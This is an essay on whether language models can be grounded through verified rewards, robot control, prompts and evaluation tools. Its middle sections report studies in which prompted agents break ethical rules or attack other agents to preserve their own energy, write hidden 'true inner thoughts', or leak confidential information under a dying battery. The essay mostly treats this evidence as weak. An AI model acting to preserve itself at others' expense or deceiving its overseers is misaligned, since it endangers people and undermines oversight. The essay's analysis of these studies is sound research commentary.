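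The exception protects his claim that text can't teach a model the consequences of physical actions, but not the claim that pretraining provides no prior. If knowledge from text becomes a useful starting point in mathematics once there is a goal and a check, it is hard to see why the same couldn't happen with cakes or drugs if somebody supplies the check. The proofs are also evidence that starting from text isn't a dead end in every field, though they don't show whether a system that learned mathematics without any human text would do better still, as AlphaZero did at Go.

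A computer-checked proof also shows the limit of a verifiable reward. OpenAI's model proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. Five experts who reviewed the result write that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, but that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced" (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*).

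They had to compare the definitions in the Lean proof with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues then wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Lean can verify whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether that statement matches what physicists mean by "Yang–Mills theory". People had to check that link, which is rather like the one between a word and what it refers to.

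### Where checks run out

Much of what people want from AI can't be checked automatically the way Lean checks proofs. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers written by leading AI agents. Kapoor and his colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the test with newer models.

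Difficulty alone can't explain the gap, because refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis would be far harder for a human researcher than writing an acceptable paper. One explanation is verifiable rewards. A model can practise on millions of problems with checkable answers, but there is no similar supply of reliable verdicts on research papers.

Checks also help after training has finished. An agent that writes a thousand proofs can keep the one that Lean accepts, even if the other 999 fail, but with a thousand papers it has to judge for itself which one is good. Comparing the two tasks therefore doesn't show how much of the gap between them comes from training and how much from filtering attempts.

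### Turning words into movements

A robot's actions have the physical consequences that Sutton says text lacks. The usual way to control a robot with a language model is to turn the model into a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movements. Google's RT-2, from 2023, was the first to be called that. Lee (2026) explains how it works in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*.

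RT-2 started as PaLM-E, a model that already handled text and images. The prompt contains the current camera image and a question about what action the robot should take to carry out an instruction. RT-2 outputs eight numbers, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". After the initial 1, three numbers give the position of the gripper, three give its angle and the last sets how far it opens. The arm moves a few inches, the camera takes another picture and the process repeats, sometimes dozens of times for one task.

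Knowledge from the internet carried over to the robot. In one test, researchers placed a can of Coca-Cola near photographs of Snoop Dogg, Tom Cruise and Taylor Swift, and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did, although she appeared nowhere in the robot data. RT-2 could also handle unfamiliar objects and work in new kitchens.

The movements had to come from another source, so Google built three test kitchens and bought 13 robots. Over 17 months, its workers steered the robots by remote control through more than 130,000 tasks and recorded the movements. These recordings give a robot examples of how it should move. Sutton often points out that no animal learns from examples of how its muscles should twitch.

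RT-2 is therefore still imitating people, even though it now moves real objects. If the operator moved to position 128, the loss depends only on the probability that RT-2 gave to 128, so it is the same whether the remaining probability is on 127 or on 5. In the kitchen, one of those mistakes might be harmless and the other might knock over the can. A reward for getting the can to the photograph would reflect that difference.

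Learning by physical trial and error is much slower and breaks equipment, whereas proof attempts can fail millions of times without damaging anything. In a July 2026 interview, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), Sutton described a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing that aims to build robots tough enough for months of experimentation, because ordinary robots are made to carry out instructions and don't survive it.

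### What robot training overwrites

Training a model to move a robot can damage what the model learned from text and images. According to *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026), fine-tuning on robot demonstrations causes models to lose most of their original vision-language abilities. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) reports that visual representations deteriorate when developers train a model directly on robot actions. Robots controlled by the resulting models cope less well with clutter, new camera angles and reworded instructions.

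This is expected, because the training objective has changed. Predicting movements in kitchen recordings seldom requires a model to tell Taylor Swift from Tom Cruise, so training can overwrite the distinction without raising the loss. Even the instruction may become redundant, because if the robot's data always pairs a carrot and a plate with the same task, a model can predict the right movement from the picture alone. *LangForce* (2026) describes a training objective that makes the movements depend on the words. One change to the architecture raised the average success rate on four simulated tasks from 55.2% to 57.5%, and the complete method raised it to 66.5%.

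Developers can protect the inherited representations by freezing their weights (leaving them unchanged) and training only an added part that produces movements. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) notes that freezing the whole original model preserves all its knowledge but reduces performance on the robot's tasks. This drop in performance suggests that the representations built from text and images are not enough for skilled movement, and that some of them have to change.

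Other methods are compromises. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) freezes the vision component and the lower half of the language layers during the first stage of robot training, and mixes in image captions. Captions protected later robot performance better than the other kinds of vision-language data the researchers tried. *Actions as Language* (2025) expresses the robot's movements in language, so that the new data looks more like the model's earlier training data. *Bring Back Language to Actions* instead merges the parameters of two trained models without training either one further.

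When a text-trained model learns to control a robot, the knowledge the robot uses may become better connected to the world, while the knowledge it doesn't use fades. Sutton and Javed would recognise this as catastrophic forgetting. It also happens when a network moves from one written subject to another, so it doesn't show that physical training and text are incompatible.

### GPT-5.1 and the toy penguin

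In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli and Martins (2026) used GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, to control a small two-wheeled robot with a camera, without any robot training. They describe the model as trained on text and images, with no experience of a body or a simulated environment. After each picture, GPT-5.1 wrote a short explanation and chose to drive forwards, reverse or turn. It had access to all its earlier pictures and explanations.

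When the task was to find and touch a plush penguin, the robot succeeded in four of five trials. In the other trial, it got stuck against a table leg, which it could not detect because it had no sense of touch. When the task was to knock the penguin over, it succeeded twice, failed to find the penguin twice, and once found the penguin but did not topple it.

Some individual moves are more informative than the totals. In one trial, the penguin was slightly to the left in the picture, and it disappeared from view when GPT-5.1 drove forwards 60 centimetres. The model inferred that the penguin must now be further to the left and turned 25 degrees towards it. In another trial, the model hit the penguin, backed up 14 centimetres to check the result, found the penguin still standing and hit it again. Backing up to check was a sensible way to gather information, and the researchers had not told the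 model to do it.

It also made odd mistakes. It kept driving forwards when the penguin was off to one side, so the robot approached in a spiral. In the trial with the 60-centimetre advance, it later lost sight of the penguin again and set off towards a different one in the distance.

Spinelli and Martins see signs of a world model in this behaviour. It suggests that training on text and images can teach a model some of the consequences of moving, which is more than one would expect from Sutton's argument. But with only five trials, four successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 28% and over 99%. The experiment also lacked a comparison with a simpler controller, such as a program that turns towards anything penguin-coloured and drives at it. Newer models may well do better.

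GPT-5.1 used what happened during a trial but kept none of it afterwards. Getting stuck on the table leg did not change its weights, so it would start a new trial with the same tendency to get stuck there. Sutton and Javed now emphasise this gap, and the experiment supports them on this point.

### Predicting what an action will do

With a world model, an agent can learn from consequences without waiting for a reward. A robot that moves once a second for an hour and finds the penguin once gets a single reward. If it also predicts what its camera will show after each move, it gets 3,600 corrections. Fang's simulated agent learned this way, though only in a small grid. Sutton likewise told Patel that an agent should learn its model of the world from everything it senses, with reward as a small but crucial part.

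A robot's predicted picture is checked against a result that its own action helped to cause, unlike a prediction of the next word in a document. In the hospital example, an agent that chose and varied the treatments itself would see the 22.5% and 35% that the notes don't show. Watching more patients without choosing their treatments, whether in person or on video, would not reveal those figures.

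Sutton thinks much current work on world models aims at the wrong level. He told an audience in Shanghai that treating a world model as a low-level physics simulator is extremely narrow, according to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026). His example of a question for a world model was whether he would be happy if he accepted a certain job. Language models are trained on many accounts of people who took jobs and regretted it, which a robot can't learn about by predicting camera images. Text may therefore be most useful for the kind of knowledge Sutton wants world models to contain, even though it can't show how a particular job will turn out for a particular person.

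MuZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned a model and planned with it in board games and Atari games. Sutton also told Sequoia, with some hesitation, that AI has no examples of a system that does this, which is too strong. Javed narrowed the claim to systems that also discover their own abstractions, such as treating a flight to another city as one step.

### Success, contact and need

A model that learns from consequences may gain a standard of success, contact with the world, or a need of its own, but gaining one doesn't guarantee the others.

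| System | What counts as success | Contact beyond text | What failure does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained with Lean | Lean accepts the proof | A formal system | Changes the weights |
| RT-2 in robot training | Matching the recorded movement | Images and arm positions | Changes the weights |
| GPT-5.1 steering the robot | Touching or toppling the penguin | A camera and wheels | Ends the trial |
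| Thirsty rat | Restoring its body water | Senses and muscles | Teaches the rat or kills it |

A model trained with Lean has an excellent standard of success but almost no contact with the physical world. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, that standard could give the model's internal states the function of tracking mathematical facts rather than people's approval. RT-2 has more contact with the physical world but a poorer standard, since its training rewards copying the operator, including the operator's mistakes. GPT-5.1 also had contact with the physical world, but each trial ended when the model judged the mission accomplished, whether or not it was right.

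A robot could have both advantages. It might learn by trial and error with a sensor that registers when the penguin falls over, so that its reward would not depend on anyone's opinion. The robot would still not need the penguin to fall. Silver and Sutton's list of grounded signals includes hunger, and an agent could learn to cook by observing whether people are still hungry after eating. It would have to track their hunger closely to do this well, but it would not be hungry itself, and it would keep running whether or not they ate.

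More training of this kind would make the agent a better cook without giving it a need. To give it one, someone would have to change what failure does to the agent. Ma and Narayanan's online worker, for instance, could have to pay for its own computing out of what it earns and shut down when the money runs out. It would then have to maintain its balance much as a rat has to maintain its body water. It would have no body and might have learned most of what it knows from text, but it could shut down if it ignored the difference between work that sounds right and work that someone will pay for.

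## Can a prompt stand in for perception or need?

Giving a language model a camera, or a balance it must maintain to keep running, takes engineering, but typing "imagine seeing this" or "your battery is nearly empty" takes a few seconds and may change the model's output in a similar way. A prompt can supply a fact, such as a thermometer reading. It can also call up structure the model has already learned, such as what fried rice looks like, or assign a role, such as a castaway with two days' water left.

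### Facts in the prompt

Engineers often "ground" a model through retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. For example, training can at best have taught a model a pharmacy's hours from an earlier year. With the pharmacy's current web page in its prompt, the model can correctly say when the pharmacy closes tonight, unless the page is wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this epistemic grounding.

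If a prompt contains "31 °C" because a thermometer measured it in a room, a colder room would have produced a different prompt. If somebody typed the figure as a joke, the room's temperature had no effect on the prompt. The model receives the same tokens in both cases and may well give the same answer. The connection to the room depends on the thermometer and the software that copies its reading into the prompt.

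Telling a model a fact about a body also doesn't give it the abilities that go with that body. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot in an office. At first, a model would steer the robot down stairs. It began to avoid stairs once the researchers told it that the robot had wheels, but it often failed to distinguish them from ramps. When it moved the robot closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning, it drove over the edge. The researchers add that nobody could list every such constraint for a more complex robot.

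In one robot-control test, the best model completed 40% of the tasks, compared with 95% for people steering the same robot, though each model had only five attempts at each task. Newer models do better at controlling robots, partly because they make better use of feedback. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several generations of models on simple tasks such as balancing a pendulum. First attempts were about equally good across most of the models, but the newer models improved much more on later attempts. A prompt that contains the results of a model's own actions can therefore be very useful, provided something measured those results.

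### Asking a text model to "see"

A prompt can also make a model write as if it is perceiving something when no sensor is involved. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, tested whether such prompts also change the model's representations. They gave captions of images or sounds to Qwen3 models, which had learned only from text. Some prompts asked the model to imagine seeing what the caption described, some asked it to imagine hearing it, and some contained no such cue.

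The model then generated a continuation of 128 tokens. Wang and colleagues averaged its activations over those tokens and all its layers to get one vector per caption. They compared the captions' nearest neighbours with those in DINOv2, an image model, and BEATs, an audio-only model.

Writing a continuation without any cue brought the language model closer to both the image model and the sound model. Adding the cue to see brought it closer still to the image model but further from the sound model, and the cue to hear did the reverse. But when the researchers took the vectors from a single pass over the prompt, before the model had written anything, adding either cue lowered the alignment. The model therefore has to write a description before the word "see" brings it closer to the image model.

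One caption was about *nasi goreng Pattaya*, fried rice wrapped in an omelette. Without a cue, the model wrote about where people eat the dish, and the caption's neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the cue to see, it wrote about rice, egg and shrimp, and the neighbours were other dishes. The cue can also make the result worse. For the caption "MOLA map of Suess", the model correctly explained without a cue that MOLA was an instrument for mapping Mars. With the cue, it speculated about Narnia and Dr. Seuss, and the caption shared fewer neighbours with the image model.

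Several controls helped to show what caused the improvement:

- Rewriting the generated text without its sensory words lowered alignment with both the image model and the sound model.
- Adding ten random visual words to each caption also lowered alignment, so visual vocabulary has to fit the scene to help.
- Rewriting a visual description as a description of sounds moved it towards the sound model, and rewriting in the other direction moved it towards the image model.
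- Replacing the instruction to imagine with a phrase such as "they imagined seeing" gave much lower alignment, so the model was following an instruction and not just reacting to a word.

Asking the model to "describe" the scene could work better than asking it to "imagine" it. Alignment also rose as the text got longer, up to 256 tokens, then fell at 512 as the model's text went off topic. At 256 tokens, the largest model aligned better with both images and sounds under either cue than under a neutral prompt.

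These results suggest that the cue works largely by getting the model to write a better caption. Koepke and colleagues also found that longer captions increase alignment between language and vision models. The cue's effect still shows something about what text-only training builds, because the model supplies the extra detail, which has to suit the scene.

The comparison used 1,024 images and 975 sounds, and looked at each item's ten nearest neighbours. It therefore tested whether the models agree about roughly the closest 1% of items, and such agreement may only mean that they group food with food. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged their own set to 15 million pairs, most of the agreement at ten neighbours disappeared. Wang and colleagues' error bars show how much the score varies when they resample the same items, but not whether the cue would still help if the set contained thousands of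 similar images, such as pictures of fried rice.

Another experiment tested whether the cue helps with a task. A model with vision captioned a set of images, and Qwen3-14B answered yes-or-no questions about the images from the captions alone. Asking Qwen3-14B to imagine seeing the scene raised its accuracy from 64.78% to 67.14% on 2,334 questions, or about 55 more correct answers. The cue did not help with arithmetic or translation questions. The improvement is small, and Qwen3-14B still relied on the model with vision to perceive the images.

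### Needs written into a prompt

Researchers have used prompts to give language models hunger, energy and power. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), a prompt describes the whole situation in words and asks the model to choose between preserving itself and following laws and ethics. The model must also write "superficial" thoughts for users to see and "true inner thoughts" that nobody will know about. A novelist given these instructions would probably invent a secret too, so an answer in this format is poor evidence that the model was hiding anything.

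Other experiments connect the words to a number that the software updates. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) describes DECIDE-SIM, a simulation in which four copies of a model try to last 13 turns. Each copy loses one unit of power per turn and leaves the simulation permanently if its power reaches zero. The copies can draw from a shared battery, give power to one another or take ten units from a grid that supplies hospitals and homes. The prompt forbids using the grid as "a major ethical violation".

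Nearly half of the 11 models used the grid substantially more when power was scarce, as one would expect if a need were driving them. But a shortage can't explain why some used it heavily even when they started with enough power for the whole game, with as many as 36 violations in a single run. Models that followed the rule survived only about half the time under scarcity, although sharing the battery properly would have let all the players survive.

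Mohammadi and Yavari then added variables for guilt and satisfaction. Guilt rose when an agent used the grid, and satisfaction rose when it gave power away or joined the others at a discussion table. Once a variable passed a threshold, the software added a description of the feeling to the prompt. This cut violations by up to 54%. Since the variable reached the model only as a sentence, a natural control would be to show the same sentence at random times. If violations fell just as much, the improvement would come from telling the agent about guilt, whether or not it had done anything wrong.

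In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave agents no goal. The agents moved around a grid, spent energy on each step and died when it ran out. Many foraged, and some attacked others for their energy. Masumori and Ikegami think the models picked up survival habits from the many examples in human writing. In the prompt, they also asked each agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings" at every step, which may have encouraged drama.

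In one test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone and warned them that anyone who stepped into it would soon die. GPT-4o set out for the treasure in every trial with a safe route but in only a third of those with poison, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead every time. An agent that cared only about the treasure would also have a reason to hesitate, because it can't collect anything if it dies on the way, so GPT-4o's hesitation isn't clear evidence of self-preservation.

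### When thinking costs energy

In most of these simulations, a model can write as much as it likes without using up the energy it is writing about. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, changed this by charging agents for every token. Five small models earned energy by answering exam questions over 30 rounds, and an agent that reached zero stopped acting unless another agent donated energy to it. Each call to a model cost

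energy = 0.015 × tokens × √size

where size is the number of parameters in billions. A 4-billion-parameter model therefore paid 0.03 units per token, and a 9-billion-parameter model paid 0.045. The prompt included the cost per token. In another version, every model paid only 0.015.

If the agents were regulating their energy, one would expect them to write less when writing cost more. Dividing the energy each agent spent by its price per token gives a rough estimate of how much it wrote. These are the figures for agents that were trying to maximise their own energy:

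| Model | Increase in price | Tokens per round at the lower price | Tokens per round at the higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 2 times | 3,700 | 3,500 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 2 times | 4,400 | 4,200 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2 times | 4,700 | 4,700 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.8 times | 7,600 | 7,800 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3 times | 10,200 | 10,000 |

Changing how much energy reasoning used made almost no difference to how much the agents reasoned. At the higher rate, Qwen3.5-9B ran out of energy after about five rounds on average, while at the lower rate it lasted all 30. Such small models may have little control over how long they reason, and larger ones might reason less to save energy. But these agents had a genuine need for energy, and they did not regulate their reasoning, which used the most.

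A single sentence about the agents' goal had a much larger effect. Agents told to maximise their own energy never donated any. When Hansen and colleagues told them to maximise the group's total, the Gemma model spent 29% of its actions donating, mostly to revive the two larger models. It ran out of energy in two of the five runs. The donations still depended on the state of the simulation, because they stopped when the lower price kept everyone active.

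When the self-interested agents had no record of earlier rounds, hard questions rose from 38% to 57% of those they attempted, apparently because they could no longer see how often they had failed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) explains that the harness, the software around the model, determines what goes into each new prompt, and that the model keeps nothing between steps except what the harness puts back. If an agent learns to be careful during a run, that lesson is therefore stored in the record, not in the model's weights.

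### Keeping a number in range

A simpler test removes the drama and asks a model to keep a number near a target. In the version by Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, the model chooses how much to add at each of 100 steps, and then

next level = current level + amount added + random change

where the random change is a whole number from −5 to 3. It averages −1, so the model needs to add about one unit per step. It earns a point for each unit it adds, but once the level is more than ten units from the target, it loses ten points for every unit of the gap. At 15 units above the target, for example, the penalty is 150. Adding five more would earn five points and raise the penalty to 200, apart from the random change.

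Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini mostly kept a single number within its range. With two independent numbers, they often did well for tens of steps and then pushed one far above its range, despite being shown the growing penalties. Their context windows were far from full. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also saw models start repeating their own earlier actions, which they call "self-imitation drift".

One plausible explanation is that the prompt contained the full history of the run. A model trained to continue text will tend to continue a long column of similar numbers, even when the latest penalty is a reason to stop. Showing the model only the current levels would test this explanation. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may well perform better.

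Every run lasted 100 steps regardless, so nothing happened to the model when a number went out of range. With one number to control, the models were therefore regulating something they didn't need, whereas Hansen and colleagues' agents needed energy but did not economise on tokens. Successful regulation is not evidence of a need, because a thermostat can regulate a temperature for years without drifting and doesn't need that temperature.

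### The robot that could not dock

In an early trial for Butter-Bench, a robot's battery really was running down and its charging dock was malfunctioning. Claude Sonnet 3.5 controlled the robot, and the software kept repeating the instruction to dock. The model at first responded sensibly, reporting that the battery was at 19% and not charging, and suggesting that a person check the dock. After more than 20 failed attempts, it was producing pages of jokes, including a therapy session for the robot's "docking anxiety" and a musical about docking to the tune of "Memory" from *Cats*.

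The model's writing became far more desperate, but the battery charge it quoted in the later outbursts was still 19%. The outbursts also did nothing to help recharge the battery, unlike the earlier suggestion to check the dock. A model trained on many stories about malfunctioning computers could produce this text without regulating anything, and each outburst in its context made another more likely. But this happened only once, by accident, and Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce it in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failure.

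The accident inspired the researchers to run down the battery deliberately and make models believe the charger was broken. They then offered to fix it in exchange for confidential information. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of a laptop screen, perhaps without realising that the document on it was confidential. GPT-5 refused to share what was on the screen but revealed where the laptop was. The researchers would need to make the same requests of a model with a full battery to show that the low battery affected these choices.

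### Telling regulation from role-play

*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* classifies the agents in DECIDE-SIM and in Masumori and Ikegami's simulation as precarious, because their own actions help determine whether they can continue. It also classifies the agents in Survival Games this way; in that earlier simulation, hunger and health determine whether an agent lives. This seems to describe how the simulations work accurately, but it doesn't show whether the agents act as they do because of their energy or because the prompt reads like the start of a survival story. Three kinds of intervention could help distinguish these explanations.

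One test of whether a model regulates a variable, such as a robot's battery charge, is to change the variable without telling the model. If an engineer drains the battery but leaves the old reading in the prompt, a model that receives only the prompt can't respond to the change, whereas a rat can respond to thirst without being told about it. But a pilot flying through cloud also depends on instruments, so a fairer test would let the model check the charge. The Butter-Bench robot had a command for this. A model that was regulating the charge should use that command before a long trip even if nobody mentions the battery, and use it more often as the charge falls.

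Masumori and Ikegami tested the opposite intervention, changing the prompt while keeping the agents' energy and the rules the same. They placed two agents side by side with little energy and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, but in 16.7% when the prompt included the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game". They suggest that the drop may mean the original attacks came from a genuine survival instinct. The drop fits role-play at least as well, because telling a thirsty person that they are in a game doesn't make them less thirsty.

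The evidence is weak either way. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. If so, a difference as large as five attacks in one condition and one in the other would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with or without the extra sentence.

Changing the words in a prompt can also give an agent a false reading, and even an agent that regulates well will sometimes believe one. A driver may run out of petrol because her fuel gauge is stuck at half full. But if a reading keeps conflicting with what happens, an agent that is regulating its energy should come to distrust it, while one that is continuing a story may have no reason to.

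That test works only if consequences persist, which is the third intervention. In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, restoring the agent's health after every encounter meant that its choices had no lasting effect on its survival. With a language model, researchers also have to decide where to store the consequences. Masumori and Ikegami's agents carried written memories forward for only three steps, while Hansen and colleagues kept ten rounds. Neither simulation changed the model's weights.

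### When the wording changes

A prompt can't be a stable substitute for perception or need if its effect depends on small details of wording. Researchers have often found that rephrasing a question changes how well a model does. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a dataset of slightly modified prompts and the task of predicting which ones will work.

Some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues tested seven models on six question sets, with 12 versions of the instructions. Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the versions. The scoring method compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the listed options, so it could miss a correct answer that the model would have expressed another way. When a second language model instead compared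 each full response with the correct answer, the standard deviation across versions fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5.

The ranking of the four open models on those questions also became more stable, with the average rank correlation between versions rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Using another model as the judge gave almost the same results. But good scoring doesn't always require a language model. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions was about as stable.

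Even so, a model's average score can stay stable across wordings while its answers to individual questions change. A model can get 80 of 100 questions right under each of two wordings, yet get 20 of the questions right under only one of them. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each set. Across all 12 versions, the answers were either all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions overall, but for only 52% of a set of very hard science questions. They conclude that wording has minimal impact on correctness, which is reasonable for a model's average score but less so for someone who asks one hard question once.

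Chance can also make one prompt look better than another, so a prompt that scores higher in one comparison may not do so in the next. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) examines how variation in the evaluation affects prompts' ranking rather than their absolute scores.

The simulation counted attacks directly, so better scoring can't explain GPT-4o's change of behaviour in the game. The added sentence also gave the model new information about the situation, so it was more than a paraphrase. When Masumori and Ikegami changed "attack and kill" to "attack and eliminate" in preliminary trials, the agents behaved much as before. Models may therefore handle a reworded question with a correct answer fairly well, but still behave differently when a new sentence suggests a different kind of story.

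### What wording cannot add

Suppose a caption reads "a bus waiting at a stop", and 60% of the buses in photographs with that caption are red. If a model sees only the caption and is asked for the bus's color, it does best by always answering "red". A prompt to imagine the scene might raise its accuracy from 45% to 60%, but no prompt that is the same for every photograph can raise it to 70% unless the model has other information about the particular photographs.

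The general rule is called the data-processing inequality. If the generated text depends on the image only through the caption, then

I(image; generated text) ≤ I(image; caption)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. A prompt can help a model use more of what the caption reveals, together with what the model has learned about buses in general. To find out that this bus is green, the model needs a camera or a report from someone who looked.

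A sentence about an empty battery has a similar limit. It can bring out what the model has learned about people and machines running out of power, and some of that will be useful, such as heading for the charger early. But it can't make the model's operation depend on the charge. The surrounding software can, as it did when it deactivated Qwen3.5-9B after about five rounds. For the need to change how much Qwen3.5-9B tends to write in the next run, someone would also have to train it on the results, so that it became less likely to write the long answers that used up its energy.

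## Can evaluation tools stand in for ground truth?

Prompting can't supply the colour of the bus in a particular photograph, but a person can look at the photograph and mark the model's answer. Developers usually have far more answers than people have time to mark, so they use tools in place of the person and the photograph. The cheapest tools tend to do the least checking against the facts.

### From crushed concrete to repeated answers

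Suppose a model writes a recipe for concrete and says that the concrete will bear a certain load after 28 days. An engineer could assess the claim in six ways, listed here from the most contact with the facts to the least:

1. Make a block, wait 28 days and crush it. For a mathematical claim, a proof checker plays a similar part.
2. Ask an expert to read the recipe and label the claim right or wrong.
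3. Compare the claim with a reference answer that somebody wrote in advance.
4. Ask a model judge.
5. Ask several models and see whether they agree.
6. Ask the same model several times and see whether it gives the same answer.

A good model judge may do better than a careless laboratory, so this ranking is not by accuracy. But however many models agree that the block held, their agreement can't show that it did, whereas crushing the block can show that the expert was wrong.

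Experts also disagree. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an essay from the Thai bar exam that three human examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. The student had reached an acceptable conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the examiners differed over how much that mattered. Three model judges gave the same essay 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The models agreed much more closely, but that doesn't show that their scores were right.

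### Why agreement can't establish truth

Suppose two models answer four yes-or-no questions whose correct answers are yes, no, yes and yes. The second line of the table flips every answer.

| | Model A | Model B | Questions on which they agree | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes, no, yes, yes | yes, no, no, yes | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Flipped | no, yes, no, no | no, yes, yes, no | 3 | 0 | 1 |

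If every model's yes-or-no answers were flipped, the models would agree just as often, but a highly accurate model would become highly inaccurate. A single model's agreement with itself has the same limitation, because nine yeses and one no are as consistent as nine noes and one yes.

Agreement between models is evidence of truth only if we assume something about how often the models are right and how their errors are related. If two models are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and err independently, they agree on 82% of the questions, and about 99% of the answers they agree on are right. If they always err together, they agree on every question and only 90% of those answers are right, so the second model adds no information.

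Inconsistency can at least reveal errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, and we can detect it without knowing which claim is true. But if both accept only the false claim, they are consistent and the check finds nothing. Across 15 open models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, while contradictions alone could prove only that at least 11% were. The check also becomes less useful as models contradict themselves less, because a larger share of their remaining errors is consistent.

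### Judges with and without the right answer

A model judge reads and assesses an answer rather than only counting agreements. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this assessment depends on whether the judge itself knows the correct answer. Finance professionals wrote 160 difficult questions with worked solutions, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing benchmark. Experts marked 1,200 responses from six models. In one task, a judge saw a correct and an incorrect response to the same question and had to pick the correct one.

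The table shows how well GPT-4o's choices matched the experts' verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| Reference answer in the prompt | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

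Without an expert's answer, GPT-4o was a good judge of questions it could answer and a poor judge of the rest. Providing the expert's answer raised kappa to 0.83, which would not have happened if the second group of questions were simply harder to mark. A much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, could mark better with experts' answers than GPT-4o did without them. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer judges can answer more questions, but developers also use them to mark harder ones.

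The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with references that GPT-4o wrote and people checked. It was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. A developer who can't tell which of a judge's own answers are correct therefore doesn't know where to trust the judge.

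A judge that relies on its own answers can even rank the worse of two models higher. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A is right on the same 80 and five more, and model B is right on the same 80 and ten more. On the other 20, the judge marks correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct. It therefore gives A 95 and B 90, although their true scores are 85 and 90. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the ranking always reverses completely when the questions have two possible answers and every model is right wherever the judge is. Real models' correct answers don't overlap this neatly, but Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that using one model's answers as the key similarly tended to inflate the scores of weaker models and lower those of stronger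 ones.

Judges also respond to style. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured a bias towards certain styles of between 0.10 and 0.76 in five models, while the bias towards whichever answer came first or second was at most 0.04. Three of the models preferred longer answers, but Claude preferred shorter ones. If longer answers keep winning, they may be better or the judge may be biased towards length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that the comparisons alone, however many there are, contain no information about how much each explains, so separating them requires trusted labels or control over how the answers look.

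### Shared mistakes

Adding more judges helps if they make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with one right option and three wrong ones. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

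Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what such overlap costs a panel. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes that would carry as much information is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

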